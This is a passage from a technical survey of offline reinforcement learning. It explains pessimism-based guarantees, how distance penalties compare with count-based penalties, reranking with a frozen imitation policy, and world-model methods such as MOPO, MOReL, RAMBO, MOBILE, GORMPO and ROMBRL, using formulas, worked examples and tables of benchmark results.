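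A dataset therefore only has to cover one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with earlier guarantees, which required the data to cover every candidate policy. The theorem also does not require the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy. If operators usually took a poor route and occasionally the best one, the learner can take the best one every time, provided the dataset has enough records of it. For problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a much better worst-case guarantee.

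The theorem assumes that each recorded outcome depends only on the recorded state and action, so a confounder would invalidate it. When the optimal policy needs an action with no records, the bound on the loss also becomes so large that the learner could miss most of the available reward without violating it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value of those regions might be high.

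*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) expresses the data's coverage of a policy $\pi$ as a single coefficient, $C^\pi$. It is the smallest number such that $\pi$ visits no state-action pair more than $C^\pi$ times as often as the data do. In a one-step choice between slot-machine arms (a "bandit" problem), an arm's coefficient is 1 divided by its share of the records. An arm with 5% of the pulls has a coefficient of 20, and an arm that never appears has an infinite one. The bound on a pessimistic learner's loss relative to an arm shrinks as $\sqrt{C^\pi/N}$, apart from logarithms, where $N$ is now the total number of records. Matching an arm with a coefficient of 20 therefore takes about 20 times as much data as matching one that accounts for every record.

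Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong without pessimism with an example in which one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. Nearly all the data come from the first arm, which is the best on average, but another arm may have been pulled only once and happened to give 1. A learner that picks the arm with the highest sample average will then choose that one. They proved that such failures can keep the expected loss from shrinking even when the best arm accounts for more than 90% of a large dataset.

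Plain imitation can do even better on data like these. If the best arm has more than half the pulls, a learner can choose the most common arm, and its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of records. With a share of two thirds and 100 records, the bound on that loss is below 0.003, whereas $\sqrt{C^\pi/N}$ is about 0.12 before constants and logarithms. But choosing the most common arm fails once the best arm has less than half the pulls, and no single setting of the pessimistic rule is optimal in both situations. With two or more states instead of one, but still a single decision each time, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal across the whole range of $C^\pi$.

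### Why a distance penalty can cost more

These guarantees apply to a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. Many methods in the previous section instead penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy, and Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, showed why this difference matters. They began with a general bound for choosing the option with the highest estimated value:

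$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \min_x\Big(\big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - \hat f(x)\big]\Big) + \max_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the true value, $\hat f$ the estimate, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the option chosen. The first term is small if at least one good option is not greatly underestimated, but the last term is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. One overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, as it did in the two-state example. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare argue that most real tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to evaluate most of them, so a policy chosen because of an overestimate will usually be bad.

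This supports some form of pessimism, but penalising distance from the behaviour policy is a crude one. Buckman and colleagues showed that it amounts to treating the value of every departure from that policy as maximally uncertain, however many records there are. In the three-action example, a million records would determine the values of actions 1 and 2 almost exactly. A learner whose penalty shrinks as records accumulate would then take action 2 every time and receive a reward of 2, while the KL penalty would still limit the policy's average reward to 1.23.

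In one analysis, a distance penalty may prevent the learner from reaching the optimal policy even with unlimited data. The version analysed there reduces to pure imitation at a penalty weight of $1-\gamma$, where a weight of 1 is full pessimism. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.01.

They tested this on a small grid with up to 200,000 recorded moves, half random and half optimal. The learner with a shrinking penalty approached the optimum as the data grew, but the learner with a distance penalty did not. They also trained neural networks on simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions per dataset. Pessimism generally preserved good behaviour and improved on it somewhat. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, although a learner without pessimism was nearly optimal on partly random data. Pessimism therefore prevented the learner from finding a much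 better policy that the data supported.

Buckman and colleagues expected that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would make distance penalties obsolete, but studies from 2026 still build on the distance penalty in TD3+BC.

### Pessimism as a bet

Theory also allows a direct comparison with the alternatives to pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied rules that give each arm the index

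$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

and choose the arm with the highest index, where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward over its $n_i$ pulls. Here $\alpha$ is an adjustment for uncertainty and can have either sign. With $k$ arms and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, they set $\beta = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$. The pessimistic rule uses $\alpha = -\beta$ and so compares lower confidence bounds. The neutral rule uses 0, and the optimistic rule uses $+\beta$.

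Suppose one arm has an average reward of 0.5 from 10,000 pulls, and another has 0.9 from 4 pulls. With $k = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $\beta$ is about 2.45. The adjustment is about 0.02 (2.45/100) for the first arm and about 1.22 (2.45/2) for the second.

| Rule | Index of well-tested arm | Index of thinly tested arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.48 | −0.32 | well-tested |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.90 | thinly tested |
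| Optimistic | 0.52 | 2.12 | thinly tested |

The pessimistic rule is right if the thinly tested arm's true mean is below about 0.5, and the other two are right if it is above. True means lie between 0 and 1 in this setting, so either choice can lose up to about 0.5. This symmetry is the intuition behind the first main result of Xiao and colleagues, which is that, with suitable confidence levels, all three rules have the best possible worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor. That loss depends on the number of pulls of the least-tested arm, so the 10,000 pulls of the other arm do not reduce it.

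The right choice here depends on the prior distribution of true means among thinly tested arms. If every mean between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, then after four pulls the thinly tested arm has a 68% chance of being better. Its expected reward is 0.61, so the pessimistic rule gives up 0.11 on average. If instead nine in ten such arms have a true mean of 0.2 and one in ten has a true mean of 0.9, the same four pulls imply an expected reward of only 0.36, and the pessimistic choice is right.

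The answer also depends on the objective. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that maximising the worst possible return and minimising the worst possible regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, can select different arms. If the well-tested arm's average were 0.4, its true mean would lie between about 0.38 and 0.42, while the thinly tested arm's could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The well-tested arm has the better worst-case return, 0.38 against 0, but its regret could reach 0.62, while the thinly tested arm's regret is at most 0.42. A learner that minimises worst-case regret would therefore choose the thinly tested arm.

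Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is best on every instance. For any algorithm, there are problems on which its loss is many times that of another algorithm with good worst-case performance, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. The ratio can be large even when both losses are tiny. In the problems used for the proof, the two arms differ by at least half the reward range, so with plenty of data even the worse algorithm almost always picks the better arm.

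Pessimism does have an advantage when there are many arms, because it needs only one good arm with plenty of records. Optimism needs plenty of records of every bad arm, since any bad arm with few records can look attractive. Suppose that ten arms differ in quality and a random five have been tested thoroughly, while the rest have one noisy pull each. The best of the five tested arms has a 78% chance of being among the top two overall, and the pessimistic rule will usually find it. An optimistic rule picks an untested arm based on a single pull, so its chance of choosing a top-two arm is only somewhat above 20%.

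The formal result compares upper bounds on the losses when a random $m$ of the $k$ arms have unlimited records and the others have one each. The pessimistic rule has the smaller bound with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is 50% for two arms when one is well tested, and 99.6% for ten arms when five are well tested. In simulations of the actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism was best also quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

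In real records, the choice of what to test is not random, and this can strengthen or reverse the result. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the behaviour policy often pulled the best or tenth-best arm. Optimism did best when the behaviour policy rarely pulled the best arm or the ten best arms and pulled all the others equally often. The second case resembles a plant whose operators have avoided an efficient setting out of caution.

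Xiao and colleagues looked for a criterion that would justify pessimism. They divided an algorithm's loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

This is because the pessimistic rule's loss is at most twice the margin of error for the best arm. In the example above, that bound is about 0.05 if the well-tested arm is best and 2.45 if the thinly tested one is. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the second bound guarantees nothing. The criterion therefore gives little weight to reward that the learner misses because the best arm has few records. It justifies pessimism when the goal is to use well-supported knowledge reliably, but it cannot show that pessimism misses little reward.

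### How much reward lies inside the data

Simulator experiments can measure part of the loss. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of CQL's penalty on an OGBench task in which a robot moves two cubes. For each strength, they measured the success rate and the share of the policy's actions that fell outside a region containing 95% of an imitation policy's actions. The share outside was smallest at a strength of 2, but success was highest at 10. With still stronger penalties, success declined and the policy did not get closer to the data. Lin, Shan and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers the critic's values so broadly that its estimates no longer distinguish good actions from bad.

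A more pessimistic setting was thus more successful than the one that kept the policy closest to the data, so closeness to the data is a poor guide for choosing the strength of the penalty. The evidence is limited to one environment, and the measure of closeness uses only two dimensions of the actions. The measure can also count a rare recorded action as outside the region, so it is not a strict test of support.

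In their main experiment, they separated imitation from improvement by training a policy only to imitate the data and then freezing it. At each step, they sampled several actions from this policy and took the one to which a separately trained critic assigned the highest value. This resembles BCQ without BCQ's adjustment of the candidate actions. Because the critic never changed the policy, it could only choose among actions like those in the data.

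Across 30 goal-reaching tasks in six OGBench environments, this "reranking" with an IQL critic averaged 68.49% success, compared with 47.89% for a policy trained under the critic's guidance and about 14% for imitation alone. The table gives the average success rate (%) in each environment.

| Environment | Imitation alone | Policy trained with IQL | Imitation reranked by IQL critic | Imitation reranked by Q-learning critic |
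|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Large | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| HumanoidMaze-Medium | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| AntSoccer-Arena | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Cube-Double | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Scene-Play | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |

Reranking beat the trained IQL policy in four of the six environments, even with the ordinary Q-learning critic in the last column. The frozen imitation policy excludes most unreliable actions from the candidates, so the critic has fewer chances to choose one.

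In a separate test on Cube-Double, the imitation policy succeeded in about 5% of attempts when it made a single proposal at each step. Success rose to 69% when the IQL critic chose between two proposals at each step, and to 77% with four. Choosing at random among 32 proposals gave only 7%, so the extra proposals alone did not help. Much of the reward that the imitation policy missed was therefore available from actions it would sometimes have taken. With the critic choosing among 32 proposals, success fell to 62%. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to unusual proposals with inflated estimates, which become more common as the number of proposals grows.

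They attribute the weak results of the trained IQL policy on the puzzle partly to IQL's cautious values, which propagate rare successes only weakly. The table gives more support to the explanation that the policy had trouble turning values into actions. With the same reranking procedure, using the IQL critic gave a score of 84 and using the Q-learning critic gave 87, so IQL's values were nearly as useful for choosing actions. Reranking proposals from the IQL-trained policy also raised its puzzle score from 32% to as much as 72%. The best score with the frozen imitation policy was 78%, but given the variation between training runs, the benefit of freezing the policy is less certain than that of reranking.

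Reranking did not improve results on every task. On one AntMaze task, the trained IQL policy succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 11% with reranking. Lin and colleagues also chose the number of proposals for each task by comparing average results over the five training runs, which again requires the simulator. On four of the 30 tasks, the best number for the IQL critic was one, which means it was better not to use the critic at all.

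Reranking also did not recover all the useful behaviour in the data. On AntMaze-Large, contrastive RL, another offline method that trains an actor with its critic, succeeded in 88% of attempts, more than twice the rate of either reranked policy in the table. It solved almost none of the puzzles, however. A low score in these environments is therefore weak evidence that the necessary behaviour is missing, since another method may find it in the same data.

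These results show that much of the missed reward lies inside the support or very close to it, but they provide no estimate of how much lies further away. Lin and colleagues note that the method is limited when valuable behaviour is missing from the data or extremely rare in it, because the imitation policy will seldom or never propose that behaviour.

### Several small steps instead of one

Another way to recover reward is to change how a regularised policy moves away from the data. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) train a chain of TD3+BC policies. The first is regularised towards the recorded actions and each later one towards the policy before it. Only the last policy acts in the environment.

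Several small steps can reach policies that no single step can reach, whatever the strength of the penalty. Suppose that an action has two components, that the recorded actions average (1, 1), and that the critic is

$$Q(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 - 2a_2^2$$

which is highest at (0, 0). If $h$ controls the size of a step, maximising $Q$ minus the squared distance from the anchor divided by $2h$ multiplies the first component by $1/(1+h)$ and the second by $1/(1+4h)$. One step with $h = 1$ leads to (0.5, 0.2). Two steps with $h \approx 0.41$ lead to (0.5, 0.14). No single step can reach that second point, because a first component of 0.5 requires $h = 1$, which fixes the second component at 0.2. Tuning the strength of a single penalty therefore cannot reproduce every result of a chain. This shows only that more policies are reachable, and whether they are better depends on the critic.

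Choi and colleagues tested chains of up to four policies on nine D4RL locomotion tasks. They varied the total step size $T$, where a larger $T$ means a weaker overall pull towards the data. TD3+BC's usual setting corresponds to $T = 1.25$.

| Total step size | TD3+BC | Chain of four policies |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

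The middle row exaggerates the chain's advantage because Choi and colleagues chose the row's range after seeing the results. The range runs from the setting where TD3+BC's average peaked to the last tested setting where the chain stayed within 90% of its own peak. It is fairer to compare each method in its better range, where TD3+BC scores 66.6 and the chain scores 79.9. The chain still gains 13 points from the same data, but it also requires more policy training.

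The source of the gain is less clear. In a control experiment, every later policy was anchored to the first policy instead of to the one immediately before it. Moving the anchor helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and lowered scores by 0.7 points on average. The chain also changes how the critic learns, because the first policy supplies the actions for bootstrapping. For the same total step size, the first policy stays closer to the recorded actions than the TD3+BC policy does, while the final policy moves further away. This suggests that the critic's training may need a tight constraint even when the final policy does not. However, Choi and colleagues caution that they did not show the critic to be more accurate.

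Longer chains of steps can also fail. With an IQL critic and policies trained by weighted imitation, adding steps improved results on Hopper's medium-replay data. But on the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, there was a setting where returns stayed high with a single step and collapsed with longer chains. Expert data leave less to gain by moving away from them, and they contain few examples of what happens after a mistake for the critic to learn from.

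### When new data become available

Letting a learner use trial and error after offline training gives some evidence about reward outside the original data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained CQL policies offline and then let them practise in the simulator for 400,000 steps, learning only from the new experience. In a controlled comparison on four tasks, removing CQL's penalty during practice matched or improved the final success rate on every task. A penalty that was useful offline could therefore prevent later improvement, even though new experience could now correct the critic's mistakes.

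But without a restraint on the policy, performance often collapsed soon after practice began, because the policy left its useful behaviour before the critic had learned about the alternatives. Cho and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty on distance from the offline policy and gradually reduced it to zero, while keeping a small part of CQL's penalty. Keeping the KL penalty at full strength prevented the early collapse but could limit final success, particularly when the offline policy was not already strong. Reducing it gradually avoided most of the collapse and gave the best average final success across six tasks.

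These experiments do not measure how much an offline learner could have gained from a weaker constraint, because the improvement depended on data it did not have. The early collapses suggest that dropping the constraint without such data would often have made the policy worse. The constraint also was not always the main obstacle. In the largest maze, practice with the gradually weakening penalty did not improve on the offline policy. When the task was to move an object with a robotic hand, the offline policy almost never succeeded, and none of the methods improved final success. Cho and colleagues conclude that such tasks may also need better exploration.

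## Generating new experience with a world model and an uncertainty penalty

Cho and colleagues first trained their policies offline, and could then improve them further by training them in the simulator. A purely offline learner has no simulator, but it can build an approximate one from its records. This approximation, called a *world model*, consists of one or more networks that predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. A policy can try unrecorded actions in the world model and learn from the predicted results. Those predictions may be wrong, so each method needs a way to limit how much the policy relies on them.

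### The shared procedure

Most of these methods adapt model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an algorithm designed for online learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied it to fixed datasets in these steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the recorded transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward.
2. Draw a state from the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
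3. Pick one network at random, sample a next state and reward from its prediction, and continue from the predicted state for $h$ steps. This sequence is a *rollout*, and $h$ is its horizon.
4. Train the critic and the actor on a mixture of simulated and recorded transitions.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the updated policy.

Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Their rollouts on D4RL lasted one or five steps. Longer rollouts accumulate more error because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Only 5% of the transitions in each training batch came from the dataset, and removing them made no clear difference.

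A world model has two advantages over a critic. It learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare, and it is trained to predict recorded next states, whereas a critic's targets contain its own estimates. But a policy trained in a world model learns to reach states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed this in *MOReL* when they trained policies in a learned model without safeguards. The policies did about as well as BCQ and BEAR at first, but on three of four simulated robots their returns in the actual environment could fall quickly after a few hundred updates.

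### MOPO's penalty and its lower bound

MOPO subtracts an estimate of the model's error from every simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the uncertainty estimate and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. The argument for this penalty starts from the gap between a policy's return in the model, $J_{\text{model}}$, and its real return, $J$.

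Imagine following the policy in the model for $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. Raising $j$ by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. The return changes only by the difference in value between the next states that the model predicts and those that really follow. Adding up these changes from $j = 0$ onwards gives

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

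$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat s'}\big[V^\pi(\hat s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $\hat s'$ is a predicted next state, $s'$ is a real one and $V^\pi$ is the policy's true value. Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but if rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, $V^\pi$ cannot exceed $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So $G$ is at most $c$ times $d(s,a)$, a distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state.

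The decisive assumption is that $u(s,a) \ge d(s,a)$ for every state and action. With $\lambda = \gamma c$, the penalty then covers the largest possible error, and

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

A policy that maximises the penalised return therefore maximises a lower bound on its real return. Yu and colleagues also proved that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the path of $\pi$ in the model. The return of $\hat\pi$ therefore falls short of a good policy's return by at most twice the penalty along the good policy's path, as in the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration.

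The theoretical weight $\lambda$ is very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, it is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues instead used weights between 0.5 and 5 on D4RL, generally chosen by how well the trained policies scored in the simulator. They also replaced the error bound $u$ with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so the lower bound does not apply to the algorithm they tested.

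*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in methods like MOPO as ensemble disagreement, which measures a lack of data. The original MOPO instead uses the predicted standard deviation, which also includes randomness in the environment, so it can penalise an action that is well covered by the data but has variable results. Yu and colleagues found that the two measures performed similarly on two D4RL datasets, but the predicted standard deviation did better on two tasks that required new behaviour.

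### When an unrecorded action passes the penalty

In the earlier three-action example, a KL penalty ruled out the unrecorded action 3. Now suppose a world model gives action 2 an estimated value of 2 with $u = 0.1$, and action 3 an estimated value of 5 with $u = 1$. The decision has a single step, so only the predicted reward can be wrong.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Action 2 after penalty | Action 3 after penalty | Choice |
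|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4 | action 3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2 | action 3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | action 2 |

The choice changes at $\lambda = 3/0.9 \approx 3.3$. If $\lambda u$ bounds the error when $\lambda = 1$, action 3 is worth at least 4 and action 2 at most 2.1, so the new action is certainly an improvement. If the data justify only the bound with $\lambda = 4$, action 3 could be worth anything from 1 to 9. The penalty then rules it out, even if the estimate of 5 is exactly right.

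The penalty fails when the networks' predictions are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low. Suppose action 3 is really worth −10 but its $u$ is also 0.1. The penalty then lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so action 3 has the higher penalised value at every $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ helps only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for the bad action.

### Four other ways to limit trust

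MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time as MOPO, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. It measures the largest disagreement between any two networks in the ensemble:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\big\|f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\big\|$$

Here $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it never leaves and where every step has a reward of $-\kappa$. There is no penalty below the threshold.

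The difference matters when a route crosses unfamiliar states and returns to familiar ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the crossing takes three steps with $u = 1$, and every later step gives 1 more reward than the usual route. Discounted to the start, the later gain is $0.9^3/0.1 = 7.29$. MOPO's penalty for the crossing is $2.71\lambda$, so the policy takes the route if $\lambda$ is below about 2.7. In MOReL, if the crossing is above the threshold, its first step leads to HALT, so the policy's training never includes the later gain. If the crossing is below the threshold, MOReL applies no penalty.

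Kidambi and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its real value. One term of the bound is $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the largest model error among known pairs and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this term is 198, almost as large as the whole range of possible returns, which is 200. In the experiments, the model's estimates were much closer to the real returns than the bound guarantees.

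The bound on the loss relative to the optimal policy also depends on when that policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. If this happens after $T$ steps, this part of the loss is at most $\gamma^T$ times the range of possible returns. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 37% of the range for $T = 100$ and 0.7% for $T = 500$. Kidambi and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better when the data do not cover the optimal policy. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts in unfamiliar regions, but gives the final state a reward of zero instead of a large negative one.

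*COMBO* (2021) avoids uncertainty estimates because they can be unreliable for neural networks. It extends CQL to simulated data by lowering the critic's values for simulated state-action pairs outside the dataset's support. It proves that the resulting values are less pessimistic than CQL's and that the policy safely improves on the behaviour policy. However, it has no way to choose its settings from offline data alone.

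*RAMBO-RL* (2022) makes the model itself pessimistic. The policy tries to raise its return in the model, and the model changes to lower that return while still fitting the data. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the model's side of this contest as

$$\min_\phi\; J(\pi,\phi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\bar\phi}\,\|\,P_\phi)\big]$$

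where $J(\pi,\phi)$ is the policy's return in the model with parameters $\phi$, and $\bar\phi$ is the model that fits the data best. The second term covers only recorded pairs. A model with a separate entry for every pair could therefore predict the worst outcome for action 3 at no cost, and the policy would avoid it as it does under a KL constraint. A neural network has less freedom, because changing its prediction for one action also changes its predictions for similar recorded ones. Any extrapolation in RAMBO thus depends on how the network generalises.

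MOBILE, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about value instead of disagreement about the next state. Each network in the ensemble predicts a next state and reward, and the critic turns each prediction into a Bellman target. In outline, the method trains the critic on

$$\hat r + \gamma Q(\hat s',a') - \beta\,\mathrm{std}_i\big(\hat r_i + \gamma Q(\hat s'_i,a'_i)\big)$$

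where $i$ runs over the networks and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. *VIPO* (2025) classes this as a lower confidence bound. For the cart and pole, the networks might disagree by several centimetres about the cart's position in the middle of the track, where it hardly affects future reward. MOBILE's penalty is then small. A slight disagreement about a pole that is close to falling produces a large one. But the method relies on the critic to recognise which differences matter. If the critic wrongly assigns the same value to a safe state and a dangerous one, disagreement between the two adds nothing to the penalty.

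### How far the policy can leave the data

Unlike a direct policy constraint, MOPO and MOReL let a policy depart far from the recorded actions with little or no penalty where their uncertainty estimates are low. MOReL's known region can include state-action pairs that never occur in the dataset, and a policy can visit states there that the behaviour policy never reached.

Yu and colleagues tested this with recordings of simulated robots running forwards. They recalculated the recorded rewards for different tasks, in which doing well required behaviour that wasn't in the recordings. In one task, HalfCheetah had to jump while running. In the others, a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle. The table gives average returns, with dashes where they reported no comparison.

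| Task | Best recorded episode | Best policy-constraint method | MOPO without penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah jump | 1,809 | 1,070 | −981 | 4,017 |
| Ant, 30° | 2,312 | 2,333 | 19 | 2,531 |
| Ant, 45° | 3,169 | – | – | 2,571 |
| Ant, 60° | 1,954 | – | – | 841 |
| Ant, 90° | 839 | – | – | −503 |

The jumping result is strong evidence that a world model can help a policy outperform every recorded episode. The gain at 30° is much smaller, and a policy constraint also matched the best recorded episode there. At 60° and 90°, MOPO did far worse than the best recorded episode even with its uncertainty penalty, so the penalty did not reliably keep the policy within the region where the model was useful.

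In these tasks, the simulated rollouts also used random actions instead of the usual actions from the policy, because this worked better, possibly by producing a wider range of states.

On standard datasets, MOPO could fail to reproduce good behaviour that was in its data. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, its normalised score was 23.7, compared with 111.9 for plain imitation and 108.7 for MOReL. MOPO's guarantee would prevent it from doing much worse than a well-recorded expert if $u$ were a valid bound and were small along the expert's path, but the estimate used in practice ensures neither condition. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still describes MOPO as often failing to recover expert-level performance from data that contain it.

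Researchers still use the penalty, however. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different policy-training algorithm for real robots.

### Penalising low density

Ensemble disagreement measures unfamiliarity indirectly. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, estimate it directly, using a generative model of how common each combination of action and next state is in the data. Their method, GORMPO, uses the penalty

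$$u(\hat s',a) = \tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p(\hat s',a),\,0)\big)$$

where $p$ is the estimated density and $\tau$ is a threshold. There is no penalty above the threshold. A log-density 0.5 below it gives a penalty of 0.46, and one 3 below it gives 0.995. The penalty never exceeds 1, so even the strangest transition costs at most $\lambda$. In the three-action example, $\lambda$ would have to be greater than 3 to rule out action 3, however far it lay from the data.

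In place of MOPO's assumption, GORMPO's theory relies on the assumption that the model's error is at most a constant times the expected density penalty, plus a fixed remainder. This can fail because the density depends on the *predicted* next state. Suppose a dataset contains many hard pushes on upright poles but none on leaning poles. If the model wrongly predicts that a hard push would set a leaning pole upright, the penalty is zero because the push and the upright next state together resemble the recorded data.

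Tumay and colleagues removed between 22% and 27.5% of the samples from three D4RL medium-expert datasets, all from a region they designated as unsafe. Adding the density penalty to plain MBPO raised the HalfCheetah score from 63.7 to as much as 89.9. On Hopper and Walker2d, MBPO scored below 5, and the best density penalty raised the scores only to 14.1 and 10.1. Adding the penalty to MOBILE raised the Hopper score from 95.2 to 113.0, while the best gains on the other two datasets were about two points. The Hopper gain is uncertain because there were only three training runs, and one poor run could account for MOBILE's lower average.

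Density models that were better at detecting unfamiliar data generally led to better policies. On Hopper, however, the diffusion model was poor at detection but still led to one of the best policies. Tumay and colleagues suggest that its penalty was close to the maximum most of the time. If so, general pessimism may explain the good result better than accurate detection. They also tuned the penalty's weight with 100 episodes in the simulator.

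The medical experiment with GORMPO concerned how quickly to reduce a heart pump's support. Different versions of GORMPO did well on patient stability or on reducing support, but no method was best on every measure. A learned simulator produced both the patients' responses and the scores, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of clinical safety.

### Training the model and policy together

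Chen and colleagues' ROMBRL extends RAMBO's contest between policy and model. It optimises the policy for its worst-case return over all models whose average KL divergence from the best-fitting model, measured on the recorded pairs, is at most $\epsilon$. If the true environment is among these models, the policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its real return.

RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, treating the other as fixed each time. ROMBRL's policy update also accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response, and how the limit $\epsilon$ would affect that change. In a test on Walker2d's medium dataset, the simple alternating update gave the lowest return, and accounting for both the model's response and the limit gave a much higher one.

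Chen and colleagues then added noise to the test environment, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of each change in state, and measured how well policies performed. The table gives average scores on nine D4RL tasks.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |

All four methods with a world model beat CQL without noise, but only ROMBRL and MOBILE still did with noise. The size of each drop in score is uncertain because the noise-free scores of the other methods came from a public repository, not the same experiment. The ranking with noise still suggests that part of world models' advantage on D4RL depends on test conditions that closely match the data.

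Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which they trained policies to control the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor with strongly random dynamics. The tracking error, averaged over three quantities, was 47 for ROMBRL, 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. Using a world model with an unsuitable form of pessimism can thus be worse than using none, as CQL does.

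### Using the model only to choose actions

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, keep simulated transitions out of training altogether. Their method, QWM, trains the policy and the critic only on real experience. When it has to act, the policy proposes several actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the search repeats from the predicted states to a small depth. The value of each proposed action is the average of two estimates:

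$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s,a) + \big[\hat r(s,a) + \lambda V(\hat s')\big]\Big)$$

The first estimate comes directly from the critic. The second comes from the simulated future, where $\lambda$ is a discount and $V(\hat s')$ is the value the search finds from the predicted state. The critic's estimate does not depend on the model's accuracy, while the second shows where an action is likely to lead.

QWM outperformed earlier methods on two sets of robot manipulation tasks, but it is an online method, so new real transitions can correct its critic. In an offline version, the critic's overestimates could affect both halves of the average, because the critic also scores the simulated states.

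### Dreamer 4 and recorded Minecraft play

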